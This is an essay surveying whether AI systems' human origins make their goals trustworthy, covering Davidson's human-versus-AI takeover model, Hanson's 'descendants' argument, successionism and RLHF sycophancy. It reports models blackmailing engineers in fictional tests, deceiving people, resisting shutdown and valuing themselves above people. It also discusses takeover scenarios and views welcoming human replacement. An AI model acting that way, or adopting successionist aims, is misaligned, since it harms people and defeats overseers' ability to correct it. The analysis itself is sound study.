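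This shows that an intelligent system must have some way of deciding what is relevant, but not that it must be ethical. A burglar looking at a house has to ignore irrelevant details just as a locksmith does. People also write a lot that they don't approve of, including crime novels and villains' speeches, and a model trained to predict text has to predict those too. When Anthropic's models blackmailed engineers in fictional tests, the researchers concluded that the models were behaving as AIs do in similar stories. A model can learn about ambition and the fear of death from the same books from which it learns fairness. If it can acquire a preference for fairness without any biological need for it, we can't rule out that it could acquire a preference for survival in the same way.

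People can understand a value without holding it, as a good con artist understands trust. Carlsmith thinks understanding still helps, because a model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, so later training can connect its motives to them. Natural selection could not connect human motives to genetic fitness in this way, because people lacked that concept until recently. Learning human concepts early makes them more likely to shape a model's motives, but that doesn't show which ones will, or how strongly.

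A value that a model holds might also be fairly durable. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even if they would be rewarded for taking it and ran no risk of punishment. An AI system that could rewrite itself might refuse to remove a value it holds for the same reason. But this only protects values the system already has, so a system that understood compassion without having it would have no such reason to refuse the pill.

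Sekatskaya also suggests that AI systems might develop such values on their own, because groups of social beings that don't forbid killing their own members tend to die out. But such a ban protects only the group's own members. Sekatskaya grants that a system that no longer needed people might see an advantage in dropping its concern for them, and doubts that it would keep values people had imposed by force.

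### Raising an AI in stages

If human values come from how humans learn, developers could try to make AI systems learn more as humans do. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) objects to the usual practice of building a very capable model first and then trying to civilise it. Minai compares this to civilising an adult raised by wolves, except that the model already has vast knowledge. Children, by contrast, learn not to throw tantrums long before they can do much damage, and people house-train puppies early. Minai proposes that an AI system should likewise grow in stages, learning values suited to its abilities at each one, until violating them becomes "mentally intolerable". The aim is for the system to behave acceptably to almost everyone almost all the time, which is about what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

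Minai would also make these systems more like animals in their architecture and drives. We can't know what it's like to be a bird, but we understand why it flies off when we approach, because we flee danger too. An AI system that doesn't age, has no kin and can copy its own mind would be much harder to understand.

This is nearly the reverse of Heylighen's view that AI is safe because it lacks animal drives. Minai considers self-preservation the most basic drive of any generally intelligent agent and expects it to lead to others, including dominance-seeking. An AI system with animal drives might be easier to understand but also more inclined to fight us.

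Nobody has yet shown that teaching values in stages works better on a large model. Late training may also do more than Minai's comparison suggests, since Anthropic has had success training on examples of an AI reasoning about its values. Minai admits that even values learned in stages could fail under stress, as people's values do.

### Measuring the values of models

Researchers have tried to settle some of this by measurement, usually by asking a model survey questions and comparing its answers with people's. Many studies use the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, family, politics and much else, most recently between 2017 and 2022. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) explains that, although values also appear in everyday speech and decisions, no other data cover so many countries in a comparable form.

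A model whose answers reflect "human values" in such a survey will resemble some people more than others. When researchers compared several OpenAI models with the survey in 2024, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. A model that answers like a liberal Swede will disagree with many Egyptians, just as a liberal Swede would. Such mismatches are ordinary between people, but they matter more when a single model advises hundreds of millions of people.

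A model can also change its answers on request. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether telling a model to answer for a country moves its answers towards those of the people there. It puts 101 questions from the survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Chinese in China. To the extent that the instruction works, the results show how well the model understands Egyptians or Canadians, but not which of the values it expresses, if any, are its own.

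The scoring can introduce problems too. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses a majority vote of five language models to sort the survey's questions under ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and benevolence. All five models assigned a question about how important friends are to stimulation and conformity, though many people would have thought of benevolence first. Agreement among the models is meant to show that a label is reliable, but they may all make the same mistake, which would then affect the human scores.

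*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares values less directly, through the morals drawn from stories, 588 written by people and 392 by GPT-4o and Gemini. Language models then labelled which of Schwartz's values each moral expressed. Gemini applied the labels much more freely than GPT-4o did, but whichever model did the labelling, the models' morals expressed the values more often than the human ones. In earlier experiments in the same study, people also strongly preferred the models' morals. The paper suggests that models may signal common values more explicitly than people do. If so, a model can seem to share our values more than other people do because it states them more clearly.

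Choices are somewhat better evidence of values than statements are. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for human players in laboratory experiments. In another experiment, successive generations of agents could donate to one another and see how others had behaved. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became cooperative, those built on GPT-4o ended up refusing to help each other, and those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only a little. These are old models, and they had no money at stake. But the three models in the second experiment had all learned from huge amounts of human text, so this training evidently leaves a lot of room for different behaviour.

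Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a single, consistent set of values more closely. Minai calls some of these values "shocking", such as models valuing themselves above people, and suspects that biases in the training data were responsible. Valuing oneself above strangers is a human trait that we might prefer models not to learn.

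Together, the measurements are good evidence that language models can express values within the human range, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had real power and nobody could correct it.

### How human-like a safe agent has to be

An agent may not need human values to be safe. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI system that people would trust to shape the whole future from one that follows instructions and reliably turns down opportunities to seize power. The first would need almost exactly the right goals, while the second could have quite strange ones as long as it refused to lie, escape or resist shutdown in the situations it actually met. Carlsmith compares it to cat-recognition software, which can be reliable enough to use even if it makes mistakes on doctored images that would never fool a person.

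Human-like goals may not be enough to prevent a takeover. An AI system that cared about the long-term future exactly as we would want could still conclude that it would manage that future better than we would, and take control. Carlsmith therefore puts more weight on how an agent judges its actions than on the outcomes it hopes for. For example, an agent that refuses to lie judges each action by whether it involves lying, so it wouldn't tell one lie now to prevent five later.

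Carlsmith finds some encouragement in current models. When they deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly seem to be pursuing goals we can recognise, such as finishing a task or preserving values they learned in training. They also often behave well in situations their training didn't cover. Carlsmith complains that pessimists count only the bad surprises as evidence.

Still, Carlsmith suspects that if we understood these models, their motives would look quite alien. That would make their behaviour in new situations harder to predict. A capable system may also find a harmful plan that its rules don't forbid. For example, a system that won't lie may look for an honest way to seize power. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when writing this, calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to make systems smarter than people reject power, and thinks we should do so as briefly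 as possible. So a shared origin may do more to help us predict what an agent will do than to make its goals good.

### A human or an AI in power

If AI systems shared our values, it might seem to matter less whether they or we were in charge. But even without an AI takeover, "we" might not be in charge, because one person or a small group might use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson asks which kind of takeover would be worse in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

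Davidson starts from the claim that current AI systems live up to human moral standards better than people do. Evolution did not aim to make people moral. It often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness when they could get away with it, and life still rewards it. Although developers may fail with systems cleverer than they are, they at least try to reward models for being honest and helpful, and they can watch models far more closely than a society can watch its members.

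However, we need to compare the people who would seize power with the AI systems that would, and neither group is typical of its kind. We know roughly how much people's values vary, but we are much less sure about future AI systems, which might turn out excellent or appalling, and this uncertainty can reverse the comparison.

To see how, suppose we score agents on how good their goals are by human standards. People's scores have a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. AI systems' scores have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 2. Both follow a bell curve, and only agents that score below −1 seize power. The numbers are purely illustrative. For a group with mean *m* and spread *s*, the average score of those who seize power is

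*m* − *s* × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (−1 − *m*)/*s*.

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve below it. For people, *z* is −1 and the ratio φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*) is about 1.53, so human usurpers average about −1.5. For AI systems, *z* is −0.75 and the ratio is about 1.33, so their usurpers average 0.5 − 2 × 1.33, or about −2.2. The AI usurpers are worse, even though AI systems are better on average than people, because AI systems have a wider spread. If AI systems also had a spread of 1, their usurpers would average about −1.4, slightly better than the human ones.

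But Davidson then argues that whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on its restraint, meaning its willingness to cooperate and respect the law. Someone with admirable goals and no restraint might take over to achieve them. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to teach restraint, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to teach good goals.

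In the example, with the cut-off of −1, about 16% of people and 23% of AI systems seized power. Suppose the same shares seize power, but they are now the agents with the least restraint in each group. Let *r* be the correlation between restraint and good goals, the same for both groups. The goals of human usurpers then average −1.53*r*, and those of AI usurpers average 0.5 − 2.66*r*.

| Correlation between restraint and good goals | Average human usurper | Average AI usurper |
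|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.53 | −2.16 |
| 0.5 | −0.76 | −0.83 |
| 0.3 | −0.46 | −0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

With these numbers, AI usurpers are worse only if the correlation is above about 0.44. Nobody knows the real figure, and it may differ between the groups. Davidson thinks the correlation could be high among people, because those who want to rule the world are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI system. But a secure and rich ruler has less reason to hurt anyone, so a human usurper might behave better once in power. Davidson also expects that an AI system able to take over would make fewer disastrous mistakes, and on balance leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

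Critics reply that the niceness of current models is a poor guide to how systems that could take over would behave. Developers increasingly train models on tasks with automatic checks, which reward getting things done. Davidson also worries that a system trained mostly in this way might care about clear plans and well-organised code, and fill the future with something of little value to anyone. Davidson suggests training coding agents in simulated companies, where they would have colleagues and customers to treat well. Training with automatic checks has grown since Davidson's note appeared in January 2025, which makes the comparison with earlier, friendlier chatbots less reassuring.

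Another reply is that hardly any human ruler would want everyone dead. Dictators want admirers, servants or enemies to humiliate, and as long as people survive, a later generation may recover. But past dictators also needed other people to run their armies and farms, and that need has limited even very bad rulers. A dictator with obedient AI systems wouldn't need other people's cooperation, and might find AI companions more agreeable. This is a serious point against the human usurper, though it is hard to test because no one has ever had that kind of power.

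### Aliens and AI systems

Aliens are a useful comparison because they would have evolved, as we did, but would share none of our culture, while language models share our culture but did not evolve as we did. In an online debate, one AI safety researcher guessed that a future run by aliens would be worth 50–90% as much as one run by humans, and that a future run by AI systems that had taken over would be worth only 10–30% as much. The researcher reasoned that aliens would be in much the same position as us, while a successful AI takeover would mean that people had failed to give the systems the intended goals.

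The other debater found this bizarre, because AI systems learn from our data and people work hard to make them share our values, and neither is true of aliens. Yet the same debater valued a future in which unaligned AI is built immediately at only 15% of one with aligned AI. After a long argument about whether AI systems would be less like us than aliens, the two debaters gave similar estimates of how much of the future's value would survive, though they used different baselines and both said they had little confidence in their figures.

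The comparison is also unfair to AI. It compares aliens who are given the future, and so could be fairly typical of their kind, with AI systems that seized it and are therefore worse than typical AI systems. In the example above, AI systems scored 0.5 on average but −2.2 among those that seized power, a large difference that has nothing to do with their origin. To measure the effect of a shared origin, we would have to compare AI systems that took over with aliens that had invaded.

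## Whether descent from us is a reason to accept an agent's goals

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would displace humanity, and welcomed the prospect. His argument starts from two kinds of inheritance, our genes and the culture we store in brains, libraries and, increasingly, computers. Culture has always depended on living people. Moravec thought that once robots could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture would no longer depend on us, and our DNA would be "out of a job".

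Moravec called these machines our "artificial progeny". Parents expect their children to outlive them and don't usually see this as a defeat. In a 1995 interview with *Wired* (archived by Elon University), Moravec said that robots would not mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it.

The argument from descent is a moral claim that we should accept an agent's goals because the agent comes from us, even where those goals differ from our own. It doesn't depend on a shared origin making the goals similar, and we wouldn't need it if AI systems turned out to have the same goals as us.

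### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, gives a more detailed version in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). It has five steps:

1. Most of what shapes human behaviour is now culture. Hanson uses the word "genes" for anything that codes for our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour, and thinks that for at least ten thousand years most human "genes" in this sense have been cultural.
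2. AI systems will carry this culture. People want AI systems that fit into their world, so they are teaching them to value things such as love, music, law and democracy. AI systems that help to build later ones will tend to pass these values on.
3. Whatever carries our "genes" forward is our descendant, so AI systems will be our descendants.
4. Natural selection generally favours creatures that look after their descendants, even very different ones.
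5. Fighting future AI systems because they seem strange is therefore an evolutionary mistake. It applies an instinct for dealing with rivals to our own offspring.

Hanson compares AI to the settlement of space. He thinks it would be a mistake to stop people from leaving Earth for fear that those who settled space would eventually outnumber those who stayed and might even kill them. His reason is that there are no space people yet, and those who will exist are our descendants as much as future Earth people are. He allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. But if we apply this exception to AI, it seems to cover nearly everyone who has or wants children, since a human child can't grow up to be a computer program. To avoid this, Hanson has to count AI systems as our descendants in the same sense as our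 children.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson insists that he means "descendants" literally. He says that in the general theory of selection, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes to exist, which tend to cause more such things. By this definition, a novel that inspires similar novels and a pebble that knocks other pebbles down a hill both have descendants.

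Nobody feels loyalty to the pebbles, so descent alone can't be enough reason to accept an agent's goals. Hanson accepts this and suggests that the descendants that most deserve our indulgence are the ones that inherit the most from us, need our support the most, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread in a wide range of circumstances. He thinks advanced AI systems will do well by these standards. But an AI system that killed human children would do very badly on the third standard, because they are our descendants too. So even if we accept Hanson's argument, it gives us much more reason to tolerate strange AI systems than dangerous ones. He didn't expect dangerous ones soon, partly because people monitor and test AI agents in detail.

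### Two kinds of descent

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, objects that Hanson muddles different kinds of inheritance. A person carries several lineages at once, including human DNA, gut bacteria and many ideas, and each has its own generations. AI systems will inherit many of our ideas but none of our DNA. On this view, people who object to being replaced are defending one lineage against competition from another, which isn't an evolutionary mistake.

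The two lineages can conflict even without AI. The same blog attributes falling birth rates in many countries partly to the time and money people spend on learning and passing on culture instead of on raising children. If that's right, our culture can flourish while our families shrink, and success for one kind of descendant doesn't make up for the loss of the other.

Hanson could point to adoption, which shows that parents can love a child as their own without passing on any of their genes. But parents don't love an adopted child because the child carries their culture. They love the child as a particular person they have looked after, and would go on doing so if the child moved abroad and forgot the family's language. Absorbing a people's culture doesn't make an outsider their heir either. For example, a student in Seoul doesn't gain a claim to run England by reading all of English literature.

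### Whether selection can tell us what to want

Even if selection favours caring for AI descendants, it doesn't follow that we should care for them. Selection favours a trait only in the sense that creatures with it leave more successors. It probably favoured jealousy and suspicion of outsiders, and hardly anyone thinks that this makes them good. Hanson himself asks people to overrule one evolved instinct, the fear of powerful strangers, in favour of another, caring for descendants. He says the fear doesn't serve its evolutionary function here, but that matters only to people who want to do what selection favours.

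In another post, *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, Hanson gives a reason to want that. Our values guide us well enough in ordinary life, but they were never meant for very strange futures. To extend them, we have to decide which of the influences that made us are really part of us and which were accidents. At one extreme, a person could embrace every influence, including the way someone happened to word a question. At the other, a person could see themselves as a product of natural selection, both genetic and cultural, whose core aim is to keep "winning" at it. They would then treat as an error anything about themselves that didn't help their descendants last. Hanson can't find a principled line between these extremes. He finds the first hard to accept, so he leans towards the second, though he admits it may feel awkward.

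A reader of the post offered a counterexample in which your descendants have two possible futures. They could become mouse-like animals without much intelligence, which aliens are fond of and carry all over the galaxy, or they could remain intelligent people, far fewer in number and confined to Earth. Both groups would last for millions of years. The first future is far more successful in numbers and spread, but most people would choose the second. If so, they want descendants with certain qualities, and calling AI systems our descendants doesn't show that they would have those qualities.

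Another reader thought that we don't need a deeper principle. We can accept that our values depend on our biology and on when and where we live, and still apply them to the distant future because they are the values we have. A principled position between Hanson's extremes is also possible: we could keep the values we would still hold after informed reflection, wherever they came from. A woman who learns that evolution explains her love for her brother needn't stop loving him. Reflection may lead different people to different answers, especially about very strange futures, and Hanson is right that this is a difficulty. But a blurred line is a poor reason to choose an extreme, just as not knowing exactly when a child becomes an adult is a poor reason to let young children vote.

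### If human values would drift anyway

Hanson has another argument, which doesn't depend on the word "descendant". Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and he thinks they will keep changing even without AI. If we are willing to leave the future to people whose values would appal us, it seems inconsistent to object to AI systems on the same grounds.

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument as a charge of bias. People who worry about AI fear future AI systems much more than they fear future humans. They expect AI systems to be more likely to commit murder or overthrow governments, and more likely to create a future with almost no value. Hanson denies both, because he expects AI systems to be more like us, and future humans less like us, than the worriers think. If he is right, the extra fear is only loyalty to our own group.

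Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't done enough to show that AI systems will be like us. People may train an AI system to fit into the human economy without giving it human values, and laws that protect people now may not protect them once AI systems hold most of the physical power. Carlsmith takes Hanson's claim about future humans more seriously. Hanson holds that past changes in values came mostly from competition, chance, and economic and technological change, and only a little from people reasoning their way to better views. If he is right, we can't count on our descendants to become wiser versions of us.

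But Carlsmith points out that even if future humans would create a world that we would find worthless on full reflection, that is a reason to try to influence their values, not to stop worrying about the values of AI systems.

Trying to influence future values can sound sinister, and Carlsmith shares some of this discomfort. But we can do it without fixing today's opinions for ever, by leaving room for changes that we would approve of on reflection. We can also do it without brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. You haven't done anything to Sally's mind, because Sally never existed. Carlsmith adds that developers training real AI systems don't create a mind from scratch with the values they want, so the worry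 about brainwashing is more serious for AI systems than for people who haven't been born.

### What the ancient Greeks would think of us

Hanson's best example is the ancient Greeks. Many of them would have been shocked by our views on slavery, women and the gods. We are glad they didn't stop us from holding these views, so perhaps we shouldn't try to control what comes after us.

Carlsmith replies that we can learn very little from our gladness. Almost any being is glad that the process which made it didn't produce someone with different values instead. If we mistakenly created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered, because interference would have led to less suffering. But their gladness would give us no reason to be pleased with what we had done. Good and terrible successors would both be glad, so their makers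 can't use that gladness to tell which kind they are making.

Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made us more like them. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. If we could persuade him that nobody is, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. On this account, the Greeks had good reason not to make us more like them, because they would have reached some of our values themselves with better arguments and more information.

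Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he denies that reasoning caused much of the change. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after careful reflection, they failed by their own standards to prevent something horrifying. If we copy them and leave the future alone, we should expect it to horrify us too. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be.

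In the Greek example, Aristotle was confident about slavery and wrong. Some of our own firm beliefs are probably wrong too, so we should be careful about any technology that would make them permanent. But this is a reason to leave room for correction, and it applies equally to correction from a neighbouring country or from aliens. It doesn't support accepting whatever our descendants happen to want.

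### How far values can drift

Another difference is that our biological descendants, unlike AI systems, will probably keep something like our brains and bodies, which limits how strange their values can become. A hunter-gatherer who visited a modern city would find most of it baffling but would recognise parents, jokes and funerals.

We can see why this matters with a simple model. Let one step be the typical change in values over a single generation, and suppose that each generation's change goes in a random direction along a line. If nothing pulls values back, their typical distance from ours after *n* generations is √*n* steps, which is about 3 steps after 10 generations and 10 steps after 100. Now suppose that human nature undoes a tenth of the accumulated distance in each generation, before the new change. The typical distance is then

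√[(1 − 0.81^*n*)/0.19].

This comes to about 2.2 steps after 10 generations and 2.3 after 100, and it never gets much larger. The two kinds of drift are hard to tell apart in the short run, but only the first keeps moving values further away without limit. AI generations may also take months, while human generations take decades.

The model assumes what the two sides dispute. Nobody has measured how strongly human nature pulls values back, and genetic engineering or brain implants could weaken that pull. Laws, customers and careful training might create a similar pull on AI systems. The range of human values is also already alarming, because it includes the values of people who ran death camps. Even so, anyone who argues from human drift has to show that AI values would drift about as far and as fast, not just that human values change.

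A violent AI takeover would also harm people alive today, whereas drift over ten generations does not. People can object to that harm without having any view about what our descendants should value in the year 2300.

### A child who becomes a murderer

The comparison with children is easier to judge if we take it literally. Suppose a couple's adult son starts killing people. They may go on loving him, visit him in prison and hope that he will change, but they should still call the police. Being his parents gives them reasons to care about what happens to him, but no reason to accept his goal of killing people. Carlsmith makes a similar point about Bob, an imaginary man who likes murder. It is reasonable to fear Bob gaining power and to try to stop him from killing your babies, and this fear needn't involve hating people who are different.

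The comparison works better for most children's goals, which are less alarming. Good parents who hoped their daughter would become a doctor still accept her decision to become a dancer, but mainly because it's her life. They would have much less reason to accept her goals if she wanted to decide how everyone else should live, and a very powerful AI system might be able to do that.

Descent also gives us no way to choose between descendants whose goals conflict. If one AI system's goal is to preserve the rainforests and another's is to cover them with solar panels, we can't accept both goals, even though both systems come from us. We would have to decide which goal was better, as we would if neither system had come from us.

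Making something may still give us duties towards it. If an AI system can suffer, the people who made it have a special responsibility not to make it miserable, much as parents have towards a child they chose to have. That would be an important consequence of descent, but it concerns how we treat AI systems, and we can treat them very well without letting them run the world.

### Who wants AI to replace humanity

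Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. It combines the idea that AI systems should make the important decisions with the idea that a world containing only AI systems could be at least as good as one with people in it. People can hold either idea without the other.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025 for helping to found reinforcement learning, is the most distinguished defender of this view. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces long extracts from a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who interviewed him. Sutton compared AI systems to children and asked whether parents would want a button that could turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. He said that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. He thought it would be OK for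 humanity to end if it were really holding the universe back from being as good as it could be.

Our horror at the button has little to do with descent. We would be just as horrified by a button that turned off a stranger's child. It is wrong because a child is a person, so the comparison works only if AI systems have a similar moral status. Sutton seems to think some of them might. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that we might regard some of them more as citizens than as tools, though he excludes systems such as self-driving cars. But we require citizens to obey the law, and we imprison those who are dangerous.

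Sutton's own research also fits awkwardly with Hanson's second step. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, a company Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from us. Such agents might inherit much less human culture than today's language models, and they would be our children only in the sense that we had made them.

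Other successionists care less about descent and more about what AI systems could become. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella wants people to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggests that we should let AI systems carry the flame if they could take it much further and have far better experiences than ours.

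The argument that people should make way for superior AI systems would apply equally to a superior alien species, so it doesn't depend on descent. It does depend on AI systems being conscious and having good lives, and nobody knows whether they will. If they weren't conscious, handing the world over to them would end conscious life. Even if they were, that wouldn't oblige people to make way for them, just as a widow needn't give up her house because the large family next door would enjoy it more.

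People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, along with people from think tanks that influence US policy. At drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived. He said that AI systems had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

This is about the weakest form of the argument from descent. A library preserves human text much more faithfully than a language model does, but the survival of the books would console few people about human extinction. The researcher might reply that an AI system, unlike a library, can act on what it has learned. But then it matters what the system does, so we still have to judge its goals.

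Not everyone at the symposium wanted humanity to end. Some hoped to improve the human body and eventually copy human minds into computers. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution and ours, although he expected only a select group to survive. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, suggests more cautiously that superintelligent AI might itself be humanity, or at least preserve much of what is worth preserving in it. This appeal to descent is more defensible because it makes our descendants' worth depend on what they preserve.

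It is hard to say how common successionism is. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Price that he often heard such views when AI researchers met socially, and that the people who hold them are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". Google's co-founder Larry Page, for example, has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. According to Vox, successionism is becoming highly influential. These are impressions, and going to a symposium doesn't mean agreeing with its organiser. Hanson is still making his case. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview in Faggella's podcast series, he argued that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that something more adaptive will probably replace the present world order. He published a post called *Don't Other AIs* in September 2026 (Hanson 2026).

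### Whether it is bias to prefer humanity

When Elon Musk objected to letting digital minds take over, Larry Page accused him of "speciesism", meaning an unfair preference for one's own species. If moral worth depends on consciousness and not on what a mind is made of, Page's complaint seems to follow from the arguments that persuaded people to take animals' interests seriously.

Vox's reporter answers that value is always value *to* someone, and that human beings are valuable to us. That may be true, but on its own it would let members of any group justify ignoring everyone else. Carlsmith has a better answer. Many people who fear AI, including Yudkowsky, would care about the welfare of an AI system that could be happy, and don't mind that it would be made of silicon. Refusing to die for an AI system's benefit isn't prejudiced in the way that ignoring its suffering because of its material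 would be, since we would also refuse if the beneficiaries were human.

If AI systems became better than us, we might resent them for the same reasons that ruling groups have resented newcomers. People who reject successionism should therefore be able to say what an AI system would have to be like before they would trust it with more power. Successionists also need to explain how we could recognise a worthy successor before it was too late to change our minds.

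The surveys described here asked Americans about AI, but not about succession. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 US citizens in May and June 2026. Three-quarters thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions, which is far from regarding it as morally superior to us. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI.

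YouGov has also found that 41% of Americans are concerned that some technology will end the human race, while 45% are not. Many of those who are not concerned presumably think extinction is unlikely, which is very different from thinking it acceptable.

The public could be wrong about what AI systems will be like, and a poll can't show whether a successor would be worthy. The poll is more relevant to who may decide on a successor. People can leave their own house to whomever they like, but the researchers who would be content for AI to inherit the world would be giving away something that also belongs to everyone else.

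## How far human approval shows that an agent's goals are good

People judge AI systems by human standards, whether they distrust these systems or would welcome them as successors. Human approval of an agent's goals is evidence that the goals are good only if people would have been less likely to approve of bad ones.

### A judge who is not independent

Suppose we think an agent is as likely to have good goals as bad ones. If a judge approves of good goals with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*, then once the judge has approved of the agent's goals, the chance that they are good is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

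| Judge approves of good goals | Judge approves of bad goals | Chance of good goals after approval | Chance of good goals after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

All three judges are equally likely to approve of good goals. The second judge's approval is much less informative than the first's because the second also approves of most bad goals.

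People who share an agent's origins can also share its moral errors. A language model trained only on Greek texts from Aristotle's time would probably have defended slavery, and most Greek readers of that time would probably have found its views sensible. Because they and the model had learned from the same books, their approval would not have shown that those views were good.

Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. If ten judges of the second kind made their mistakes independently and all approved, the chance that the agent's goals are good would rise to about 76%. If they all made the same mistakes, it would stay at 53% however many we asked.

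A shared origin isn't always a problem, though. Two children who learned arithmetic from the same good teacher will agree with each other and usually be right. So we need to know whether whatever shaped both our standards and the agent's goals tends to produce good values.

### Evolutionary debunking arguments

Some philosophers argue that natural selection does not track moral truth. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain the reasoning with a story in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief is in fact true, since one species grows wild in the north-west. But you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have convinced you whether or not it was true.

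The argument about values has the same structure:

1. Natural selection strongly shaped our values.
2. Natural selection does not track what is really good.
3. If a process that doesn't track the truth gave us a belief, and we have no other support for it, we aren't justified in holding it.
4. So our values are unjustified.

The first premise is much more plausible for some values than for others. Selection surely has a large influence on parents' love for their children and a much smaller one on people's opinions of copyright law.

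The philosopher Sharon Street defends the second premise by arguing that we have no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce. Good eyesight did help them, for example by letting them avoid cliffs. Some philosophers reply that selection might have led us to moral truths indirectly. For example, it made us dislike pain because pain usually accompanies injury, and pain may in fact be bad.

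The third premise allows for other support, and people disagree about what could provide it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think the argument undermines selfish values but leaves impartial concern for everyone intact. François Jaquet uses a similar argument against our preference for our own species. These arguments are *local* because they apply to only some of our values and leave us others we can use to correct those.

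A *global* argument challenges all our value judgements, and critics reply that it proves too much, because it would undermine our belief that torture is wrong along with our taste for revenge. Telling an AI system to follow whatever moral theory is true wouldn't avoid the problem, because the judgement that it should do so is also a value judgement. Dale and Saad accept that when an argument threatens so many of our beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. A global argument also can't give us a reason to oppose an agent, since it undermines our disapproval as much as our approval.

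The global argument matters less for a value mismatch than it seems to, because an agent's goals can differ from what its makers want on reflection whether or not there are moral truths independent of us. Local arguments still matter, because learning where a value came from may change what we want on reflection. For example, someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong might reconsider after concluding that this feeling dates from a time of constant scarcity.

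Dale and Saad warn developers that an AI system that faithfully follows people's present preferences may inherit values that wouldn't survive this kind of scrutiny. One could be a bias against digital minds, if our sense of who matters reflects whom our ancestors could cooperate with.

An AI system could also come across debunking arguments itself. If it never encountered them in training, it might change its values after release. Developers can't easily hide the arguments from a system that can search the internet. A system trained to accept all of them might soon have few values left. Training it to accept only the good ones is risky too. A system that learned to distrust tribal instincts because they lead to speciesism might also discard loyalty to friends and family. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence over what the system does.

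### Training on human ratings

Evolution shaped our standards long before anyone built an AI system, but developers connect a system more closely to those standards when they train it on people's approval. They then can't treat the same kind of approval as an independent check on the result.

In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to score well with this second model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does when a user is mistaken. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear.) In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another,

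new odds of agreeing = old odds × *e*^(*βd*).

Here *d* is how much higher agreeing answers score than correcting ones, and *β* is how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. Training exaggerates whatever preference the raters have. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time. After training, it agrees 40% of the time if *βd* is 1, and 65% if *βd* is 2. If people slightly prefer to be corrected, so that *βd* is −1, agreement falls to 8%.

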